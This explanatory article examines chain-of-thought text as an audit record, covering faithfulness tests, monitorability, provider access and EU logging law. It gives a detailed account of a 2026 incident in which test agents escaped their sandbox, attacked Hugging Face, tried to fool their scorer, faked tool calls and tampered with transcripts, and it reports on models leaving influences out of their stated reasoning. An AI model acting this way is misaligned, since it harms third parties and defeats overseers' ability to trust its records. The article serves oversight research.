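# Chain-of-thought reasoning as a transparency tool: why free-text rationales are hard to compare across models and to aggregate

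## What a chain of thought is, and what transparency asks of it

A chain of thought is the text that a language model generates before its final answer, and the answer can depend on it. Like a person's rough working on paper, it often restates the question, tries an approach that fails, tries another and checks the arithmetic. Because most of it is in ordinary language, people read it to learn why a model did what it did. Developers have also automated the reading. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the monitoring system that OpenAI described in October 2026 includes an AI reviewer that checks the recent conversations, reasoning and tool use of agents (models that act through software tools) for deception and unauthorised actions.

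How much such a reader can learn depends on where the text comes from.

### How a model generates text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, written P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. Software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning on different runs, and sometimes to different answers.

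Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, leave out the chance and write the loop as a function. Let f be the model, which takes any string of tokens and returns one next token, and let the dot stand for "followed by":

f⁰(x) = x

fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x))

The model starts with the prompt x. At each step, it takes the prompt and everything it has produced so far as input, then appends its output. The answer is the last part of the resulting string. The model produces it the same way as the reasoning, from an input that includes the reasoning, so an early token can affect the answer. But the model may give earlier tokens almost no weight.

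Writing more can help a model because it allows more steps of computation in sequence. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At each position, a layer can use what the layers below it computed there and at earlier positions. Information only moves up the stack, so the number of layers limits how many steps of computation can follow one another before the next token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that a result from a late layer can get back to the early layers only through a written token, and compares the chain of thought to working memory. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and the cups are swapped two hundred times. A model that has to answer at once must work through all the swaps inside its fixed stack. If it writes down the ball's position after every swap, each step needs only the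 last position and the next swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that the gain depends on the number of intermediate tokens. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input piece by piece and keeps track only of which of a fixed set of states it is in (the cups are such a case). Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer that answers immediately cannot do this for every such machine. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that with T steps of chain of thought, a transformer can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve.

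These theorems concern what some transformer could do with ideal parameters. They don't show that a particular model uses its written steps, or that a human can understand them. Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks. They also argue that humans can understand it by default, because models trained on human writing strongly tend to use words in their usual senses. But they acknowledge that other relevant reasoning may never appear in the text.

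What counts as "sufficiently difficult" changes over time. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, can complete a much larger set of tasks without a chain of thought. Press reports attribute this to a "looped" transformer, which passes data through the same layers several times, allowing more computation before any token appears. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed these reports.

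### How reasoning models learn to write at length

At first, users got a chain of thought by asking for one, with a prompt such as "Let's think step by step". Korbak and colleagues are somewhat suspicious of text obtained this way, because it is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else the model produces. Later, developers began training reasoning models specifically to write long chains of thought before they answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of its o1 model, credits large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely.

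The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own recipe. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe a first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and a training loop that is simple in outline:

1. The model receives a problem with a known answer, for instance in mathematics, and a template that asks for a reasoning process and then an answer, each between its own pair of markers.
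2. It generates both.
3. A fixed rule checks the answer against the correct one and checks that the output has the required format.
4. The reward follows from these checks, and training adjusts the model accordingly.

Nobody grades the content of the reasoning, yet during training the responses grew to hundreds and thousands of tokens, and the model began to check its work and try alternatives without being explicitly taught to.

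The text was also hard to read, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore began with thousands of examples of conversational, human-looking reasoning, trained for consistent language, and later added a stage aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness. R1's reasoning is readable partly because some training stages aimed to make it so, and an auditor should not take its readability as a sign that the text is an accurate account.

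Korbak and colleagues see a reward that depends only on the answer as the main opportunity, because if training does not penalize reasoning for looking bad, the reasoning can contain things that training would remove from a final answer, such as an intention to misbehave. But such a reward also gives the model no reason to describe its own computation fully or correctly, since a misleading paragraph that helps it reach the right answer gets the same reward as an honest one.

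### Three kinds of text that pass for "the reasoning"

A user who clicks "show reasoning", an engineer who opens a log and a manager who asks a chatbot to justify an answer may be looking at three different things.

The **original chain of thought** is the sequence of tokens the model generated before the answer. These tokens were part of the model's input when it produced the answer, so they could have influenced that answer.

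A **reasoning summary** is a shortened or rewritten version of the chain of thought that a provider shows in place of the original, as OpenAI did with o1. It is generated in a separate pass over the original text and plays no part in producing the answer. The summary may not accurately reflect the original text, which itself may not accurately reflect the model's computation.

An **explanation written after the answer** has the answer in its input, so the answer shapes the explanation. Such explanations are common in software work. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) summarises an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI. According to the analysis, coding agents hand over their code with a write-up of what they did and why, and human reviewers tend to go along with the stated intent. The researchers expect this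 weakness because they applied hazard-analysis methods to companies' public disclosures, but they did not measure how often it occurs.

A chain of thought can come before an answer without helping to produce it. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a chain of thought that takes part in the computation from one that merely rationalises, where the model has in effect already fixed its answer and then generates plausible reasoning that plays no causal role. In a long agent run, the same text can both explain and influence actions. For example, a note written after the agent deletes a file may explain the deletion and also affect what the agent does next.

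Psychologists have long made a similar distinction for people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people who explain their behaviour afterwards often have no direct access to its causes and offer whatever reasons seem likely. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that thinking aloud during a task is better evidence than explanations an experimenter asks for later, because people thinking aloud only voice what they already have in mind.

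### Faithful, plausible, monitorable

The standard terms for judging such texts come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which discusses explanations of language-processing models in general. The paper defines plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model".

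An invented case shows how far apart the two can be. A housing office uses a model to decide which of two repairs comes first, and the model gives this rationale:

> The leak in flat 12 could reach the wiring in the flat below. The broken lift at number 30 is a nuisance, but the stairs are in good order. The leak comes first.

This rationale is sensible. Suppose that every fact in it is correct, but that the model always chooses the first request in the list. If the same two requests are reversed, it writes an equally sensible paragraph about a tenant at number 30 who cannot manage stairs and a bucket that will hold the leak until Monday. Both rationales are plausible, but neither is faithful. A faithful one would be "The leak is first in the list, so I choose the leak", which is less convincing but far more useful to whoever has to fix the system.

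Even careful reading would not expose the first rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures plausibility and should play no part in tests of faithfulness, since people who could see whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also warn against testing faithfulness by comparing an explanation with the correct answer, because a faithful account of a wrong decision will contain the mistake. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached the prediction. In that situation, they write, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

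The housing rationale is unfaithful because it justifies a choice that something else had already determined. Davies and Bearman list two other ways a chain of thought can fail. The model may need the extra tokens for its computation even though the words do not correspond to that computation. The model may also encode information in its choice or order of words that an ordinary reader cannot see, which is called steganography.

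Jacovi and Goldberg proposed asking how faithful an explanation method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, rather than judging it simply "faithful" or "unfaithful". Their reason was that any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it departs from the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts their definitions and their idea that faithfulness comes in degrees, but leaves open how much faithfulness is enough.

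Some researchers would rather not depend on faithfulness. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions", for example whether the agent is about to do harm. Monitorability depends on both the model and the monitor. A model that reasons faithfully in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that can't read French. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses the term a little more loosely in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), for what makes a system easier or harder to monitor.

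Guan and colleagues score monitorability as

TPR × TNR

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of cases with the property that the monitor catches, and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. They avoid plain accuracy because models misbehave at different rates. If a model cheats in one run out of a hundred, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time, and its score here is still zero.

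This is a reasonable goal for catching misconduct, and a chain of thought can serve it even while misdescribing much of what happened inside the model. But auditors usually want to know something else, such as why a particular repair had to wait. If the monitor has to predict whether the order of the list influenced that choice, it needs evidence about what caused the choice, and most of the difficulty of judging faithfulness returns.

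### Three demands on a record

A chain of thought used as an audit record, a stored account from which someone else can later check a decision, should meet three requirements. It should be complete, it should report the real causes of the answer, and it should be in a form that lets an auditor compare records from different models and count how often a given reason occurs. A record can meet any one of these requirements without meeting the others.

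A chain of thought can be complete in two senses: the archive holds every token the model generated, or the tokens include everything that mattered. Researchers measure the second with coverage, which *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed alongside legibility. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes legibility as whether a human can follow the reasoning, and coverage as whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reproduce the final answer. Suppose a model remembers the answer to a famous puzzle from its training data and writes out a textbook solution before giving it. Coverage is perfect because any reader could get from the solution to the answer, even though the model got the answer from memory.

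Sometimes the record states a real cause but omits another. For example, "The leak is first in the list" may be a real cause, but the record may not mention that the model also passes over any request without a photograph.

Comparability is the easiest of the three to create artificially. The housing office could require every model to pick from a fixed set of reasons, such as "danger to the building" or "access for tenants", and count the picks over a year. The counts would be easy to compare across models, but they would give the wrong reason for every decision by the model that follows the order of the list, because "came first" isn't one of the options.

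Even faithful text isn't divided into units that can be counted. One model may give its real reasons in four lines and another in forty paragraphs, half of them about ideas it then drops. Free text has no rule for whether a dropped idea is a reason, or whether a consideration that appears three times counts three times. The developers' own published results can't be readily compared either. Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define legibility differently and, when they report on faithfulness at all, evaluate it in different ways.

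## The chain of thought as an audit record

Auditors usually review a decision well after it was made. At the invented housing office, a tenant might complain in March about a repair that the model put off in October. By then the office may have switched to a newer model and the employee who approved the decision may have left, so the auditor would have only the records that someone chose to keep.

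### What has to be on file

Besides the chain of thought, a complete file includes the prompt (with any standing instructions that the office's software adds), the documents the model looked up, every tool call and its result, the answer, and what the employee did with it. In the housing case, the prompt matters most because it shows the order of the list.

The auditor also needs some assurance that nobody has changed the file. A common method is to compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the text, and store it separately from the file. If the hash still matches, the auditor knows that this is the text the software saved in October, but not whether the reasons in it are true or whether the software saved everything.

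The file also has to identify the exact model version, the tools the model could use and the sampling settings, which control how random the choice of each token is. A product name is too vague, because a provider can change the model behind it. The chain of thought doesn't supply these details, since a model has no dependable access to its own version or settings.

Deciding how long to keep these records is hard. Reasoning text is bulky and often contains personal data, so the office has good reasons to delete it early, but complaints and court cases that may require it can take years.

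### Why running the model again is not a replay

An obvious way to check a decision is to put the same input through the same model and see whether the same reasoning comes out. It almost never will, because of the chance involved in picking tokens. Suppose that at every step the model gives one token a probability of 99% and another token 1%. Two runs then pick the same token with probability

0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802

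and the chance that they agree on 1,000 tokens in a row is 0.9802¹⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. Real probabilities vary a lot from token to token, but reasoning texts are often much longer than 1,000 tokens.

An operator can sometimes turn off random sampling, so that the software always picks the most probable token. Even then, the computed probabilities can differ slightly between runs. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in the last digits, and a provider that processes many customers' requests in one batch may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. These differences change which token is picked only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but one changed token can change the rest of the text.

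Model updates cause a bigger problem. A provider may replace the model behind a name, retire an old version, or edit the hidden instructions and filters around it, and the customer may not notice. Someone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can get close to a true replay by keeping the same weights, software, type of hardware and random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of random choices). This isn't enough for agents, because the web pages, files and other agents they dealt with will have changed.

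Reruns are still worth doing because they provide evidence about the model's general behaviour. If the auditor runs the October request a hundred times, and then another hundred times with the list reversed, the results will show whether the model tends to favour the first item. But the saved text is the only record of what the model wrote in response to the original request.

### What providers hand over

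Customers often can't save the original text because they never received it. The table shows what developers offered in 2025, according to their documentation, to customers who used their models through an API (the interface for other software). These terms change, so an auditor should keep a copy of the terms that applied on the day of the decision.

| Developer | What the customer can read | What else the customer gets |
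|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary, on request | Encrypted reasoning to send back with a later request |
| Anthropic (Claude 4 models) | A summary | The full text in encrypted form; readable access only by arrangement with the company |
| Google (Gemini) | A summary, on request | Encrypted "thought signatures" to send back with a later request |
| DeepSeek (R1) | The original text | The weights, for anyone who wants to run the model themselves |

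The encrypted text lets the model continue its earlier reasoning in the next request. The customer can store it but can't read it, so it would help an investigator only if the provider still had the key and agreed to use it.

When OpenAI launched o1 in 2024, it hid the original chain of thought from users, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep the chain of thought usable for monitoring. Hiding the text for competitive advantage benefits only the company, but the monitoring reason deserves to be taken seriously. If customers read the full text, a company has a reason to train the model to make it presentable, which would give up the advantage that Korbak and colleagues see in rewarding only the answer.

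To see what a summary loses, suppose the housing model had been unusually candid and had written this:

> There are two requests, the leak first and the lift second. The default is to take the first unless something looks off, and nothing does. The lift request has no photo anyway. I need a reason for the write-up, so I'll cite the wiring in the flat below.

A summary for the customer might read:

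> Compared the two repairs and gave priority to the leak because of the risk to the wiring below.

The summary has a basis in the original, and nobody set out to deceive. But a summariser that must produce one readable sentence tends to keep what looks like a reason and drop remarks that seem like asides, which here were the evidence. The summary also leaves out the order of the ideas and the remark about the photograph. A reader who has only the summary can't tell whether the original never mentioned the order of the list or the summariser omitted it.

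Outside evaluators negotiate their access to chains of thought, and may get far more than customers do. The investigators of the July 2026 incident, described below, read original chains of thought inside OpenAI's offices, but they could publish only thirty passages word for word because OpenAI treats the text as intellectual property.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets record-keeping rules for high-risk systems, which include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits.

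Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on the market, and let the organisation using it monitor how it operates. The article lists specific items to log only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

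Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Providers develop the system or have it developed and put it on the market under their own name, while deployers use it in their work. If the housing model counted as high-risk, the office would still need to have the October log in March but could perhaps delete it in April.

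Both duties cover only logs that the organisation controls. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model may receive only summaries of the model's reasoning, in which case it can't keep the full text. So even if "logs" is read broadly, the duties would often cover only what the model's developer chooses to share.

Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions the right to ask the deployer of an AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system that the Act lists by area of use, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

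None of these articles mentions reasoning text or requires anyone to generate, keep or disclose it. A deployer that answers an Article 86 request by pasting in the model's rationale will normally leave out what role the system played, such as whether an employee looked at the model's answer before acting on it. If the rationale is unfaithful, the person receives a wrong explanation that is convincing enough to discourage an appeal. Lenders in some countries already have to give reasons in a more structured form, which has its own problems.

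Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Articles 12, 19 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their area of use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Article 86 is in a different chapter, with a general starting date of 2 August 2026, but it depends on the high-risk classification, and the rules for that classification were also postponed. It is therefore doubtful that anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

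### The July 2026 incident: what investigators could read

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, then spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), shows in unusual detail how reasoning text can help an investigation.

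They had about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run and including its original chain of thought. They also had a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

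The reasoning text explained behavior that would have been very puzzling from a list of actions alone. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers to their tasks, and OpenAI's scoring would have accepted those answers. They still spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. In their reasoning and messages, they wrote that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had reached the answer by a forbidden route. OpenAI ran no such check, and the investigators could identify this mistaken belief because the agents had written it down.

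The investigators needed three visits to get a nearly complete set of transcripts. On the first two, they worked with about 285 that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check coverage, they randomly sampled messages from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They could trace only three of the 15 sampled messages that concerned Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for another six.

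This test needed a second source because Wijk and colleagues could not have counted what was missing using only the transcripts. Even the final set had gaps, because some transcripts broke off early and others had lost stretches when an agent's computing environment reset. The investigators estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The integrity of the transcripts was worse. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, agents had faked tool calls, so the transcript showed one command or result while the computer had done something else. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this method, but they can't exclude subtler cases, and an earlier search for deception had missed the fakes. Auditors tend to trust a log of actions more than a model's account of itself, but here agents had tampered with the log and often discussed the tampering openly in their chains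 of thought.

A separate search for agents planning to manipulate their own chain of thought found nothing. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Wijk and colleagues don't know why the agents worried so little about readers. One of their guesses is that OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the models may have learned that they wouldn't be graded on them. If so, the candour depends on how OpenAI trains its models, and investigators shouldn't assume that another company's agents will be as candid.

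The transcripts also did not record when individual actions happened. The investigators took times from moments when an agent saw the date or a clock, and estimated the times in between. When they hid about 139,000 known times and predicted them from their neighbours, the median error was about 12 seconds. But the known times cluster together, so the test mostly covered times that were easy to estimate, and the worst prediction was about nine hours off. Anyone trying to establish which agent had an idea first would have to allow for these errors.

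The investigators could not query the research model or replay the incident, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model afterward. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could test, for example, whether an agent that knew how the scorer worked would not have attacked Hugging Face.

### What they inferred about motive, and how sure they were

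Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers. Part of their evidence is a count of motives, for which they had AI agents label every motive that appeared in the reasoning of each of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour.

| Motive expressed in the reasoning text | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
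| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These labels add up to 367, or between three and four motives per agent, so the table doesn't show which motive was the main one. An AI agent told to choose one main motive for each chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records of other attempts for about 30. The investigators consider the two hard to separate, since an agent might want another agent's record to learn how the scorer had graded it. They also say they had no time to check the labels carefully.

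Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, which would make a stolen solution useless to them. The most active coordinator on the board devoted most of its assignments to ways of making a cheat look legitimate. I give this evidence more weight than the count, but it also consists largely of what agents wrote.

The transcripts show more directly whether the agents knew they were out of bounds. Searches of samples of 10 to 30 transcripts found many agents that acknowledged the attack was outside their task and none that concluded it was allowed. One agent noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and ended with, "We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

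The evidence on concealment is weaker. Agents often wrote about getting past automated security checks but very rarely about hiding from people. Yet some attached harmless-looking descriptions to harmful changes in Hugging Face's code. Wijk and colleagues consider this one of the clearest signs of deception they found, and they infer the deception from the descriptions themselves. A count of stated intentions would miss an agent that deceives without discussing it.

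Some counts also depended on the definition used. A strict search found that at least 20% of agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier, looser criteria, which also counted some other tampering with the scorer, gave about 50%.

The largest doubt arises because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of the analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the investigators could not have covered the material in six days without this help. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In the case of the harmless-looking descriptions, one analysing agent failed to make clear that the behaviour was deceptive. A second, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had if anything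 overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. They are less sure of their conclusions here than they would be for a simpler incident.

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of reasoning. The published report quotes thirty of them, paraphrases the rest, and marks phrases whose meaning the investigators had to guess. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

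### What the text could not settle

OpenAI's own technical report on the incident instead emphasizes the models' attempts to solve their evaluations, and describes the attack as a by-product. According to the report, agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. This is compatible with an interest in the scorer, but someone who read only this account would probably picture agents looking for answers.

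The same report points to a possible cause that no agent's reasoning could have established. According to OpenAI, the research model was in training during a period when agents already had an unauthorised message board and internet access, which may have taught it to look for both. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future independent investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, as well as how the agents' reasoning developed. METR expects a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months.

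The recorded chains of thought also did not lead to a quick response. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's investigation began with an alert on 19 July from a security tool that had detected unusual account activity, and OpenAI connected the alert with Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI's plan of action now includes more monitoring of chains of thought.

### Whether later investigators will have as much

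Investigators in July had long, mostly readable reasoning and messages in something close to English. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) warn that such conditions may not last in *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities, and count investigating incidents as one of the main uses of oversight, along with audits before release and monitoring during use. They call the chain of thought the most informative signal for monitoring at present, and among the most compelling evidence for persuading decision-makers to act. They also identify more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and judge that the newer methods aren't yet mature enough to make up for the loss.

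Two of the possible changes would especially affect investigators. Agents now store memories and exchange messages as text, but future systems might use lists of numbers that people can't read. An investigator could then learn very little from a copy of a message board or notebook. Models might also keep changing their own weights between sessions. The model that caused an incident on Monday would then no longer exist on Friday unless someone had saved a copy, and the version number in the log would not identify it.

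The experts disagree about how likely some of this is. For example, they dispute whether today's systems will be replaced by ones that use "latent" reasoning, which takes place in a model's internal state and produces no text. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which summarises the report, adds that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some of the loss could go unnoticed. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track these properties and report changes. Investigators would then know before an incident how far they could rely on a given model's reasoning text.

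*Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), published in November by the legal outlet Lawfare, argues that AI undermines accountability when nobody can monitor it, and that gains in capability must not make AI harder for people to scrutinise. It starts with the Hugging Face attack and discusses it alongside incidents at other companies, including one in which Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

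The July investigation gives this argument considerable support. Without the reasoning text, investigators would have found it much harder to distinguish agents that knew they had left their task from agents that had misread its limits, and those failures need different remedies. But accountability also concerns people, and examining their decisions requires other kinds of records. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using an improvised message board. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. To find out why, an investigator would have to ask them or read their messages to each other from that day.

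## What models leave out of their stated reasoning

The July investigators could count the motives that agents wrote down, but not influences that no agent mentioned. To detect an omission, a researcher needs to know a cause of the answer from a source other than the model's own account. Researchers usually supply that cause themselves. They plant a hint, called a cue, in the prompt and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

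### The cue test

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B.
2. Ask again, adding a cue that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. Keep the case only if the answer moves to D.
4. Read the chain of thought from the second run and check whether it credits the professor's remark.

The result is the acknowledgement rate:

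acknowledgement rate = (kept cases in which the chain of thought credits the cue) / (all kept cases)

Step 3 provides the evidence that the cue affected the answer. The two prompts differ only in the cue, so if the answer changes to the option the cue names, the cue probably caused the change. But a model that is unsure may change its answer anyway. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes a check in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered 198 graduate-level science questions twice, with no cue. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. In a test whose cues point to the correct answer, as in the Anthropic evaluation METR was examining, those 16 could be mistaken for cases where the cue influenced the model and the model didn't mention it.

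Cues that point to a wrong answer reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Suppose a model changes its answer on 15% of questions between two runs without a cue, and switches to each of the three other options equally often. About 5% of questions would then pass step 3 by chance. If 20% pass in the real test, up to a quarter of the kept cases may have nothing to do with the cue, and the chain of thought in those cases would be right not to credit it.

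Step 4 also takes judgement, because a text can repeat the professor's remark without using it in the reasoning that follows. Researchers usually have a second language model, called a judge, label the first model's text. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows that the rates depend on the labelling method.

### The first results

Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which came before reasoning models. For one cue, they reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the models often picked the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The chains of thought never mentioned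 the pattern, and when it led a model to a wrong answer, the model still argued for that answer in detail.

The experiment is evidence against a simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer. According to the blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, Turpin and colleagues did refute this picture, but it is unclear why anyone would have expected it to hold for a language model.

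*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on reasoning models with six kinds of cue. In cases where the cue had changed the answer, the chain of thought cited it as an influence about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises two further findings. Chains of thought that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that cited it, so length does not indicate disclosure. When models learned to exploit cues for reward through reinforcement learning, their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

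Reasoning models may still disclose more than their predecessors. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model from the same company.

### Twelve open-weight models

*Lie to Me* extends the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine developers. Young used 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from a broad set of academic exams and 198 from a set of graduate-level science problems. Each model answered every question once without a cue and six more times, each with a different cue, for a total of 41,832 runs. All six cues for a question pointed to the same wrong option, chosen at random.

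One cue only reordered the options. It changed just 186 answers and gave the models no text to acknowledge, so Young left it out of the acknowledgement rates. The other five cues changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought relied on the cue to reach its answer.

| What the cue told the model | Answers moved | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|---|
| It had picked this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
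| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Across all five cues, the judge found that models credited the cue in 69.7% of the cases where their answer changed. It found no credit in the other 3,115. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate, 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the highest, 89.9%. Model size explained little of the difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

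Models were least open about social pressure from the professor and the supposed earlier answer, though Young had expected them to be least open about the data tags and the grading system. He suggests that safety training may lead models to comment on stolen answers and rigged grading, and that admitting to deference may conflict with their training to reason independently. His experiment doesn't test either explanation. If the pattern holds elsewhere, it is a problem for auditors, because office decisions are influenced far more often by a manager's opinion or last month's decision than by stolen answers.

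Models may also acknowledge a cue more often when it misleads than when it helps. Young reports a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A wrong hint conflicts with the rest of the reasoning, which gives the model a conflict to discuss, while a correct hint does not. All the cues in *Lie to Me* were wrong, so its rates may overstate how often models acknowledge cues in general.

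Young found an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double the 39% that Chen and colleagues had reported. He names three likely reasons: his cues were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The low figures from 2025 therefore don't apply to reasoning models in general, and buyers can't treat 74.8% as a fixed property of DeepSeek-R1.

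### When only the thinking text mentions the cue

These models return a chain of thought and a visible answer, which may include an explanation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compares the two texts and calls the chain of thought "thinking tokens". Young searched both texts for words connected with the cue, such as "professor" or "unauthorized", in 10,506 cases where the model gave the cued answer. These cases came from the same experiment, this time including the reordered options.

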